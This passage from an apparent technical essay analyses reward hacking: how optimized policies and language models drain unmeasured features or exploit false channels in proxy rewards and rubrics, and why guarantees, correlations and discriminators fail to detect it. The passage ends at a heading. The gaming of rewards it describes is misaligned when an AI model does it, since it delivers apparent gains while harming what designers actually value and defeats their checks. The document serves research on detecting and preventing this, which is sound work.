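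These formulas use only averages of the features and the proxy, so in principle the method doesn't need the density ratio, which caused a lot of trouble in the unrestricted version. Liu and colleagues could have computed $Q$ directly from their sample runs of the reference policy. Instead, they estimate it from the current policy's runs, reweighted by the discriminator's density ratio, which reintroduces the discriminator's errors.

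Whitening also requires every feature, and every combination of features, to vary under the reference policy, since otherwise $Q$ has no inverse. If a combination hardly varies, its weight can be very large without violating the variance constraint. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against dropping the combinations that vary least, which is the usual shortcut when the list of features is long.

### Non-negative weights before and after whitening

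Liu and colleagues state the sign constraint for the original weights but impose it on the whitened weights. The two constraints are the same only if $Q$ is diagonal, meaning that no two features vary together. Speed and headway on the same road probably do vary together.

When two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of −0.6, the proxy is proportional to their sum, and $r$ is 0.447, the two candidate rewards are the first feature alone, with weights $(1,0)$, and the second alone, with weights $(0,1)$. Both are legitimate. After whitening, however, their weights become $(0.95,-0.32)$ and $(-0.32,0.95)$, so the new constraint excludes both and leaves no candidates.

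With a correlation of +0.6, the new constraint makes the set of rewards too large. It allows the whitened weights $(1,0)$, which stand for 1.19 times the first feature minus 0.40 times the second, a reward the original constraint rules out. The guarantee is then lower than necessary but still valid. With a negative correlation, the set can exclude the true reward, so the guarantee can be false. Weights are mainly needed to handle trade-offs, and features that trade off against each other may well be negatively correlated.

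### The test with missing features

Liu and colleagues trained Linear Max-Min in the traffic and pandemic environments. They left out glucose and the language model, where the proxy has a single feature, and tomato watering, where the reward does not split naturally into features. They computed each policy's worst case over weighted sums of the proxy's features, and again over weighted sums of the true reward's features. The true reward's features include commute time instead of speed in traffic, and add political cost in the pandemic simulator. They again assumed correlations of 0.3 and 0.7.

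| Policy | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true reward's features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO\* | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

When the worst case was restricted to the proxy's features, Linear Max-Min appeared certain to beat the reference policy. Once the test included the missing features, both guarantees disappeared. A designer who trusted the positive numbers would have been assuming that the list of features was complete, which the calculation does not check. Unrestricted Max-Min had no positive guarantee to begin with, and its worst case did not change.

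An incomplete feature list can still lead to a good policy, even if the guarantee computed from it is wrong. In the pandemic simulator, Linear Max-Min still had the best worst case of the four policies after the missing feature was counted, and it earned the most true reward. In traffic, it fell slightly behind Max-Min in the second test, but its true reward of −675 was higher than Max-Min's −750 and close to ORPO's −666.

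How Linear Max-Min earned its reward in the pandemic simulator matters, though. Because the reference policy there incurs almost no political cost, the difference between a policy's two gains is the political cost it added. In standard deviations:

| Policy | Gain in proxy reward | Added political cost | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 1.75 | 2.79 | −1.04 |
| ORPO\* | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 |
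| Max-Min | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Linear Max-Min | 7.60 | 3.95 | 3.65 |

Linear Max-Min added more political cost than ORPO, the policy that reward hacked, but its true reward still rose because its proxy gain was even larger. (The unstandardized results imply a true gain of about 2.6 instead of 3.65, probably because of a misprint.) If political cost had twice the weight in the true reward, Linear Max-Min would have lost 0.30 standard deviations, while Max-Min would still have gained 1.25. The reference policy's behaviour doesn't show which weight is right.

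This also casts doubt on the −0.17. If the reference policy incurs no political cost, the weight on political cost does not affect the mean, variance or correlation, so it can be arbitrarily large. The worst case for Linear Max-Min and ORPO then has no lower limit, while the values for Max-Min and ORPO\* do not change, so Max-Min would rank first. Liu and colleagues report that $Q$ was invertible in their experiments, which is possible for the three training features but not for a list that includes a feature that is always zero.

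Under the full correlation set, the linear method lost most of the protection Max-Min offers. Its unrestricted worst case was −11,900 in traffic and −682,000 in the pandemic simulator, compared with −268 and −63 for Max-Min.

Liu and colleagues also tested the policies on typical rewards. At each of several correlations with the proxy, they drew 1,000 sets of weights between 0 and 1 for the true reward's features and averaged each policy's return. Max-Min had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. Linear Max-Min did best near its training correlation, at about 0.3 in traffic and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the pandemic simulator.

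### Reading the weights

Liu and colleagues suggest using the worst-case weights to diagnose a proxy. A large weight would mark a feature that the policy leaves vulnerable, and the designer could then revise the proxy. In traffic, the weights of the final policies were largest for headway in most cases, so Liu and colleagues conclude that headway is the feature most exposed to reward hacking.

The published weights do not support such a specific conclusion. In 12 of the 16 sets, the squared weights sum to about 1. The variance constraint requires this of whitened weights, but it would be a coincidence for weights on the original features. The number labelled "headway" is therefore probably the weight on a mixture of headway, speed and acceleration. Recovering the weight on headway itself would require $Q$, which the paper does not give.

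The diagnosis also depends on when the weights are measured. During Linear Max-Min's training in the traffic environment, acceleration had the largest weight and headway's settled near zero, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign that acceleration was the main weakness. For the finished policy, they report weights of 0.07 for acceleration and 0.76 for headway, and suggest that acceleration may be less prone to exploitation. In the pandemic simulator, the weights fluctuated throughout training.

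At least one set of weights cannot be right. The weights behind the 0.65 guarantee are 0.001, 0.23 and 0.02. As whitened weights, they give the reward a standard deviation of 0.23, but it needs to be at least 0.7 to satisfy the correlation constraint with $r=0.7$. Either the weights are misprinted, or the solver failed to meet the constraints and 0.65 is not a worst case.

The weights can at most confirm an omission that the designer already suspects. While political cost was off the list, no weight could reveal it, however much of it the policy added. Once the researchers put it on the list, it received a weight of 0.95 for ORPO and 0.97 for Linear Max-Min, the two policies that incur it, and 0 for the other two. A designer who can compute a feature can check for such a change more simply by comparing the feature's average under the trained and reference policies.

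### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes an older approach that also starts from a list of features, but focuses on what the designer could have learned while writing the proxy. It treats the proxy as evidence only about the environment for which the designer wrote it, and assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour there.

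In their main example, a designer programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps contain dirt, grass and targets, but no lava. Let $f(\tilde w)$ be the list of average feature totals when the robot optimizes a proxy with weights $\tilde w$ on the training map. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ P(w)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot f(\tilde w)\big)}{\sum_{w'}\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot f(w')\big)}.$$

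Here $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the proxy, $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies, and the sum (an integral for continuous weights) runs over all the proxies the designer could have chosen. True weights become more probable if the chosen proxy leads to better behaviour under them than the alternatives would. Because no training map contains lava, the lava total is zero for every proxy, and the lava weight cancels out of the fraction. The formula therefore leaves lava's true weight as uncertain as before, even if the proxy gives lava a weight of zero.

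To choose a path, the robot samples weights from this distribution and maximizes its reward under the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this robot usually avoided lava on test maps where lava covered 5% of the squares, while a robot that optimized the proxy directly often drove through it. The method also helped in a test where two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava. The robot went to a target on which both agreed.

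Planning for the worst sample needs a baseline, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path is best in the worst case. Of the three baselines tested, setting the average features from the training map to zero worked best. The correlation set does the same thing by giving every candidate reward the same mean under the reference policy. Taking the worst sample separately at each step also worked much better than taking it once for the whole path, probably because a small sample seldom contains one set of weights that is bad for every kind of terrain.

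Inverse reward design depends less on a complete list of named features than Linear Max-Min does. In a harder test, the robot observed 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the designer had no lava indicator. The designer fitted a linear reward to examples of dirt, grass and targets. The robot still avoided lava about as well as before, because many linear rewards that fit the training terrain equally well give lava a low value. When the designer instead used a classifier to sort each square into the familiar terrain types first, the robot did much worse. This sorting is a non-linear transformation of the observations, so the method had to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and estimate its uncertainty. A robot that optimized the proxy directly also did worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

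Some linear function of the observations still has to come close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that probably none would if the robot observed only the red, green and blue values of each square. The function need not be linear, however. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over possible true rewards and a feasible way to update it. But no function of the observations could account for a consequence that leaves no trace in them, as might be the case for political cost in a real epidemic.

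The two approaches also protect against different failures. Inverse reward design assumes that optimizing the proxy works well in the training environment, and guards against failures in new situations. But the traffic proxy already fails in the training environment. $f(\tilde w)$ would describe cars standing on the ramp, which the formula would treat as evidence for rewards that favour standing cars. The correlation set avoids this because it uses how the two rewards vary together under ordinary driving, not the behaviour that results from optimizing the proxy.

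Both methods can be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids lava but also unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. Later papers also collect more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combines them into one estimate of the true reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an algorithm proposes new environments and treats each proxy the designer writes in response as further evidence.

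## Why optimization shifts onto unmeasured features

Linear Max-Min's positive guarantees disappeared once the test included features missing from its list, but a missing feature does not always cause a loss. In the four-outcome example, the proxy omits $u$, which reduces the true reward only when the policy lowers $u$, as the trained policy did. Training on $m$ pushes a policy to lower $u$ only if lowering $u$ makes $m$ easier to raise.

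### Draining and false channels

*Substitution* is a change of behaviour that gains or keeps proxy reward by changing unmeasured features. In *draining*, the policy gives up something valuable that the proxy leaves out and uses what this frees to earn proxy reward, as when the cars that stop on the ramp sacrifice their passengers' commute to speed up the highway. In a *false channel*, the policy raises the proxy by changing something that has no value to the designer, as when the tomato-watering robot stands at the sprinkler.

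In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) models both problems with a worker who puts efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$ into two tasks. If the employer values $a_1+a_2$ but measures only $a_1$, the measure has an omission. If the employer values only $a_1$ but measures $a_1+a_2$, it has a false channel. Suppose effort costs the worker $\tfrac12a_1^2+\tfrac12a_2^2$ and the employer pays a bonus $b$ per unit of measured performance. With the omission, the worker chooses $a_1=b$ and $a_2=0$. The employer misses out on $a_2$, but it would have been zero without the bonus too. With the false channel, the worker chooses $a_1=a_2=b$. The effort $a_2$ is wasted, but $a_1$ is as high as it would be without the false channel.

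Gibbons points out that this cost function leaves out tasks that compete for the worker's attention. If they do compete, the omission leads to draining, and the false channel also takes effort away from the real work, just as a robot standing under the sprinkler can't water tomatoes.

So omitting a feature does harm only in combination with something else. Draining requires a shared resource, such as road space, or a side effect, such as the political damage from early restrictions. A false channel requires a flaw in the measure, and it lowers the true reward only if using it takes up a resource or has a side effect. Without such a link, optimization does not push the missing feature in either direction, although the policy may still move it by chance.

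### Paying for one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic treatment of this coupling. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the tests cover.

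In the model, a teacher spends $t_1$ hours on tested basic skills and $t_2$ hours on higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays a bonus $\alpha$ per hour's worth of basic skills. The teacher has a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work, so that this cost falls at first and effort is positive even without a bonus. The teacher adds hours to each task until another hour costs as much as it pays, which means that

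$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_1}=\alpha,\qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_2}=0.$$

Differentiating the second equation gives the effect of the bonus on the unmeasured task:

$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1}=-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $C_{12}$ is how much an extra hour on one task raises the cost of a further hour on the other, and $C_{22}$, which is positive, is how much an extra hour on the unmeasured task raises the cost of a further hour on that same task. The bonus reduces $t_2$ if the tasks compete ($C_{12} > 0$) and increases it if working on one makes the other easier ($C_{12} < 0$).

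For example, let the cost be $\tfrac12t_1^2+\tfrac12t_2^2+k\,t_1t_2-c\,(t_1+t_2)$, with $c$ chosen so that the teacher spends 4 hours on each task without a bonus. If an hour on basic skills is worth 1 to the school and an hour on higher-order thinking is worth 3, the initial value is 16. Then introduce a bonus of 3.

| How the tasks interact | $k$ | Hours on basic skills | Hours on higher-order thinking | Value to the school |
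|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| They are independent | 0 | 7 | 4 | 19 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 8 | 6 | 26 |

The measure, the omission and the bonus are the same in all three rows, so whether the bonus does harm depends only on how the tasks interact.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus. Its sign depends on $B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}$, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of another hour on each task. With competing tasks, this is $1-3\times0.5=-0.5$, so any positive bonus reduces total value. The school would do best to penalize high scores slightly, but if teachers can lower their students' scores without effort or penalty, it should pay no bonus.

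In their most extreme case, the agent cares only about total hours worked, so any bonus on one task draws all the effort to it. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's timeliness but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed wage. This resembles keeping the reference policy when no trained policy has a positive guarantee. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the tasks no longer compete for the same worker's effort and the bonus can stay.

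For a trained program, the counterpart of a teacher's taste for or dislike of work is whatever the program has to give up in its environment to earn more proxy reward. A designer may not know what that is before training.

### A high correlation can come from things the policy cannot change

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons explains the argument behind this with the two-task model. Let the goal be $f_1a_1+f_2a_2$ plus noise and the measure $g_1a_1+g_2a_2$ plus noise. The best bonus rate is then

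$$b^*=\frac{\lVert f\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows $(f_1,f_2)$ and $(g_1,g_2)$. The correlation between the goal and the measure does not appear in the formula. A company's earnings and its share price may correlate strongly because the business cycle moves both, yet a manager who is paid on earnings may neglect long-term investments that only the share price reflects.

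The difference can be large. Suppose the reference policy sets $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $+1$ or $-1$ by separate coin tosses, and the goal is $a_1+N$, where $N$ is an outside influence with standard deviation 3. Two possible proxies are $a_2+N$ and $a_1+M$, where $M$ is a separate influence with the same standard deviation. Training on either proxy makes the action in that proxy always $+1$.

| Proxy | Correlation with the goal | Gain in true reward | Guaranteed gain |
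|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2+N$ | 0.9 | 0 | −0.13 |
| $a_1+M$ | 0.1 | 0.32 | −0.91 |

The formula of Liu and colleagues gives a worse lower bound for the proxy with the low correlation, even though that proxy is as good as any and the one with the high correlation is useless. Both bounds are correct, because the formula allows for the possibility that the correlation comes from something the policy did not change. A designer who knows which actions move the proxy and the goal together has information that $r$ does not contain.

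In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, Budde (2006) shows that the angle is not enough when tasks interact. In Budde's example, the measure rewards two tasks equally, but only one is valuable. If the tasks are independent, the best bonus achieves half of the highest possible surplus. If they help each other, it achieves three quarters, because doing the valueless task makes the valuable one easier. If they compete equally strongly, it achieves one quarter. Budde concludes that the relevant angle is between the actions the measure leads to and the best actions.

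### Attributes that share one resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies similar reasoning to the state of the world. It describes a state $s$ by $L$ attributes, all of which a person values, and gives a robot a proxy that increases with only $J$ of them. A constraint $C(s)\le0$ determines which states are possible. $C$ increases strictly with every attribute, so when $C(s)=0$, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum $b_i$. The robot raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

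Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 1 and the others at 7:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
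|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises at first because revenue and engagement were scarce, then falls as the system takes too much from the other two features.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in Theorem 1 that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would relax the constraint and let the robot slightly increase some attribute that the proxy contains. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final. They call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not even be a bad one.

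The proof works because every attribute uses the same resource. If two attributes had separate limits, say at most 5 each, lowering one would not make room for more of the other, so the robot would have no reason to lower it. The theorem does not apply to such a constraint, because it does not increase strictly in both attributes.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited loss in terms of the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$. If this set is closed and bounded for every $u$, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes utility arbitrarily low, provided some missing attribute can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some $u$, there is a proxy that a robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

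The set is usually bounded because of diminishing returns. Suppose two attributes always add up to zero and the proxy contains only the first. If utility is their sum, the robot can exchange the second for the first indefinitely while utility stays at zero. If utility is $-e^{-s_1}-e^{-s_2}$, each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, and utility falls from −2 at $(0,0)$ to about −20 at $(3,-3)$ and about −148 at $(5,-5)$.

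The loss in the recommender example is limited. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is above zero, so the robot stops lowering diversity and well-being at zero, and utility never falls below 14.14. How much utility can be lost depends on how far the attributes missing from the proxy can fall, which the environment determines, not the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work within the model. The first is for the robot to hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in utility. They admit that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this gains nothing, because a robot that destroys a great deal for a tiny increase in the proxy does harm before the first revision. But if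 the robot lowers missing attributes only as far as necessary to raise the proxy attributes, the person can increase utility in small steps by listing the attributes whose value is highest relative to the resource they use. In the recommender, the person should list revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop. Combining the remedies, with only the most and least valuable attributes free to change at each stage, reaches the best possible state. These remedies all require the person to know how valuable each attribute currently is, including those that were too hard to put in the proxy.

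### The finite-evaluation argument

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that under five axioms, every optimized AI agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover. The axioms are that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation has fewer, that the agent responds to the evaluation, that it divides a limited budget of effort among the dimensions, and that tools interact. The last axiom matters only for agents that use tools. It assumes that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that a fixed fraction of tool pairs each add another, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other.

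Let $w_i$ be the weight the designer gives to dimension $i$ and $r_i$ the weight the evaluation gives it. The agent acts as if its own weight were $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ on an evaluated dimension and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ on any other, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designer's objective. The *distortion index* $D_i$ is the agent's weight divided by the designer's. It equals $1-\lambda$ for every unevaluated dimension, the lowest of any, and Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions get less effort than in the ideal allocation.

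Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality is the square root of effort, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The evaluation covers only the first dimension, with the correct weight of 1. The indices are then 1 and 0.5. The agent puts 80% of its effort into the first dimension instead of the ideal 50%, so total quality is 5% below the ideal.

Wang and Huang propose computing the index before deployment to predict which dimensions will get too little effort. The index ranks the dimensions correctly in this example. But they also state, wrongly, that an evaluated dimension gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. If the evaluation gives the first dimension a weight of 0.8, its index is 0.9, yet it gets 76% of the effort. Because the dimensions share a budget, an index is meaningful only relative to the others.

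Wang and Huang's proof uses a stronger assumption than the axiom that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality. It assumes, through the agent's weights, that the evaluation gives some dimensions no credit at all. The axiom alone is not enough, because a single score equal to the designer's own weighted sum has one dimension, however many quality has, and optimizing it produces the ideal allocation. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but one direction is enough if it matches the designer's weights. The proof also needs the shared budget. If each dimension had its own budget, the agent would use each one in full and there would be no distortion.

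The result also compares the agent with an ideal, not with a reference policy. In the example, the ideal total quality is 1.41 and the agent reaches 1.34. A reference policy that spent only half the budget, divided evenly, would reach 1.00. The agent does better than that, so it has not hacked its reward under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

If the number of interactions between tools grows with the square of the number of tools, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions covered falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit. This would follow if less coverage always meant more distortion, but they do not prove that it does, and in their own model it does not. The table assumes that every pair of tools interacts, that the designer can run five checks per tool, and that all dimensions matter equally, and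 it gives losses in total quality compared with the ideal.

| Tools | Quality dimensions | Share evaluated | Loss if $\lambda=0.5$ | Loss if $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| 29 | 435 | 33% | 5.7% | 42% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 90% |

When the agent partly shares the designer's objective, the loss peaks and then shrinks as coverage falls, because an evaluation that covers almost nothing has little effect on how the agent divides its effort. The loss keeps growing only in the limiting case where the agent follows nothing but the evaluation. So the danger of adding tools depends at least as much on $\lambda$ as on coverage, and Wang and Huang did not measure $\lambda$ for any real system.

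### Proxies that include every attribute

A complete list of attributes does not rule out a bad result either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people do. They assume that the possible combinations of attributes form a bounded set. Its *Pareto frontier* consists of the combinations where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that some such proxy drives human value down to $\eta$ or below, however the optimizer works, if and only if some point on the frontier has a value of $\eta$ or less.

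They illustrate this with a system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. A proxy can increase with both and still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and ignores satisfaction completely.

The size of the loss depends on how wrong the trade-off is. Suppose people value $2a+b$, where $a, b \ge 0$ and $a^2+b^2 \le 100$. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance under the reference policy, each proxy has the correlation shown.

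| Proxy | Correlation with human value | Human value at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $2a+b$ | 1 | 22.4 |
| $a+2b$ | 0.80 | 17.9 |
| $a+10b$ | 0.53 | 11.9 |
| $b$ alone | 0.45 | 10 |

Leaving $a$ out is the extreme case of giving it too little weight, and the result does not change abruptly when the weight reaches zero. A designer who adds a missing feature with a token weight therefore gains little. The bounded set limits the damage, because no proxy that increases with both attributes can lead to a human value below 10, the lowest on the frontier. For human value to reach its minimum, the set must contain a point that is neither better nor worse than any other on all attributes at once, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but not very natural.

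They also give an extreme case of a false channel. Two trains approach a junction whose two switches allow four settings. The proxy agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. More generally, they prove that for any continuous value function on a bounded continuous world, a proxy can be nearly right almost everywhere and still have its maximum at the worst state. They note that these theorems show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

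### When correcting one bias leads to another

Researchers can test substitution directly in language models because developers know several biases of the reward models they train against. Reward models often score long answers too highly, so developers penalize length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tests this remedy with GRPO, a common training algorithm. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model's confidence and accuracy shifted from their levels before training. Neither changed in the control run without a penalty, so the penalty caused the shift, not reward training itself.

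*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that features such as length and confidence correlate with quality and with each other, so suppressing one moves optimization onto the rest. A small model shows when this would happen. Let the proxy be $0.8$ times length plus $0.6$ times confidence, with the two features independent and of equal variance. If training can move the policy by one standard deviation in total, it raises length by 0.8 and confidence by 0.6. If length is removed from the proxy, confidence rises by 1 instead, because the limit on total movement couples the two features. If each feature has its own separate penalty on movement, removing length leaves confidence at 0.6.

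This model does not fully fit the experiment, because it predicts that confidence would rise somewhat even without a length penalty. Brevity itself is another possible explanation. Short answers have less room for caveats and working through a problem, so the penalty could change confidence and accuracy even if the reward model had no bias towards confident answers.

A related experiment concerns rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judging model checks for each answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors by the judge from omissions in the rubric. A weak judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, which opens a false channel. Stronger judges reduced this problem, but they did not stop the trained model from neglecting qualities that the rubric left out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language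 Models* (2026), which credits the experiment to Mahmoud and colleagues, gives the results. The rubric-based judge preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the scores changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
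| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a particular medical fact. Every added statement makes an answer longer and could be wrong, so meeting these criteria has side effects on qualities the rubric didn't measure. The rubric also had false channels. For example, a model could meet the criteria for safety advice, which carried 8.4% of the weight, by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor.

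These results clearly show draining, but they don't show that fixing the judge caused it, since the rubric had the same omissions when the judge was weak. The evidence that correcting one bias makes another worse is therefore thin and comes mainly from the length experiment. A stronger test would give a judge several known biases, correct one at a time and measure the others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that would allow this, because the researchers insert the biases into the judge themselves. They have used it to study how easily a model discovers and exploits different biases, and to detect when hacking begins.

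## Why measured quantities do not reveal the shift

The guaranteed gain can be positive for a policy that does harm by reducing an unmeasured feature. The guarantee falls when behaviour changes in ways that the proxy does not explain, so it should fall for such a policy. But the designer has to compute it from data, and data that omit the feature can also omit the change. In that case, the other checks a designer might run give equally good results.

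### Eight outcomes

Suppose an outcome has three features, $m$, $v$ and $u$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and all eight combinations are equally likely under the reference policy. The proxy is $m$. The designer also records $v$ to watch for side effects, but nobody records $u$. The true reward is $0.6m+0.8u$, which has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy. Assume for now that the designer knows this correlation exactly.

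Training raises the average of $m$ from 0 to 0.8 and leaves $v$ at 0. It also lowers the average of $u$ to −0.8, perhaps because the two features compete for a resource. The features remain independent. The policy's gain is $0.6\times0.8-0.8\times0.8=-0.16$, so it has hacked its reward.

Each row of the table combines two outcomes that differ only in $v$, which makes no difference here.

| $(m,u)$ | Reference policy | Trained policy | Density ratio | Density ratio without $u$ | True reward |
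|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(+,+)$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| $(+,-)$ | 0.25 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| $(-,+)$ | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $(-,-)$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

With all three features, the divergence is 1.69 and the mean proxy reward $p$ is 0.8. The guaranteed gain is therefore

$$0.6\times0.8-0.8\times\sqrt{1.69-0.64}=-0.34,$$

and a designer who insists on a positive guarantee will rightly keep the reference policy. With only $m$ and $v$, the divergence is 0.64, which equals $p^2$. The penalty vanishes and the formula gives $+0.48$. In the four-outcome example, the same omission overstated a real gain. Here it turns a loss into an apparently certain gain.

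### Why the penalty comes out too small

If the records omit $u$, outcomes that differ only in $u$ look the same. Their density ratios merge into an average, weighted by how often the reference policy produces each outcome. In the table, 0.36 and 3.24 merge into 1.8. Averaging removes variation, and the chi-squared divergence is a variance, so it shrinks:

$$\chi^2_{\text{full}}=\chi^2_{\text{recorded}}+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid\text{recorded features})\big].$$

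In this example, the decomposition is $1.69=0.64+1.05$. The last term cannot be negative, so dropping a feature never increases the divergence. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, the general result that discarding or transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

The proxy depends only on recorded features, so leaving out the unmeasured feature $u$ does not change $p$. It can only shrink the penalty, and so can only raise the computed guarantee. The missing term is largest when the policy has changed $u$ most. If $u$ had fallen only to −0.4, the term would be 0.26 instead of 1.05, and if $u$ had not moved, it would be zero.

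The full divergence would not show that the policy did harm either. If the policy had raised $u$ to $+0.8$, the divergence would still be 1.69 and the guarantee −0.34, although the gain would be 1.12. The full data do give a correct measure of how much the designer cannot account for.

This does not contradict the theorem by Liu and colleagues, which requires the density ratio over complete state-action pairs and a true reward that is a fixed function of those pairs. The incomplete records meet neither condition, so the designer has put the wrong divergence into a correct formula.

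### Checks that the policy passes

Compare the draining policy with a harmless one that raises $m$ to 0.8 and leaves $v$ and $u$ alone.

| Check | Draining policy | Harmless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of $v$ | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation $r$, re-measured on reference behaviour | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Divergence estimated from $m$ and $v$ | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| $r$ estimated by raters who cannot see $u$ | 1 | 1 |
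| Actual gain | −0.16 | 0.48 |

No rule based on the first five rows can separate the two policies, however cleverly it combines them.

The proxy score is high because training raised it, and the score does not depend on what the policy gave up to raise it. Measuring the known feature $v$ would reveal only side effects on $v$. A designer could measure a hundred more features of this kind and still see no change in any of them.

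Re-measuring the correlation on reference behaviour gives 0.6 again because training has not changed the reference policy or either reward. With these numbers, the correlation is also exactly 0.6 on the trained policy's behaviour. A correlation does not depend on averages, and the damage is a fall in the average of $u$. This may help explain why Pan and colleagues found that proxies often still correlated well with the true reward after a policy had hacked them. A designer who had true scores for the trained policy's outcomes could detect the loss by averaging them, but not by correlating them with the proxy.

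With only $m$ and $v$ as inputs, the discriminator can at best learn the density ratios 1.8 and 0.2. Its loss then settles at 1.18, so the designer would not see the loss stuck near 1.39 that exposed the undertrained network in the traffic experiment. Adding $u$ as an input could lower the loss to 1.01, but a designer who has never thought of $u$ has no reason to expect that.

A similar gap can occur even when the simulator contains all the relevant information. The traffic policy observes only its own cars and their immediate neighbours, so a discriminator with the same inputs could not detect cars queued further back on the ramp.

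### Raters who cannot see the feature

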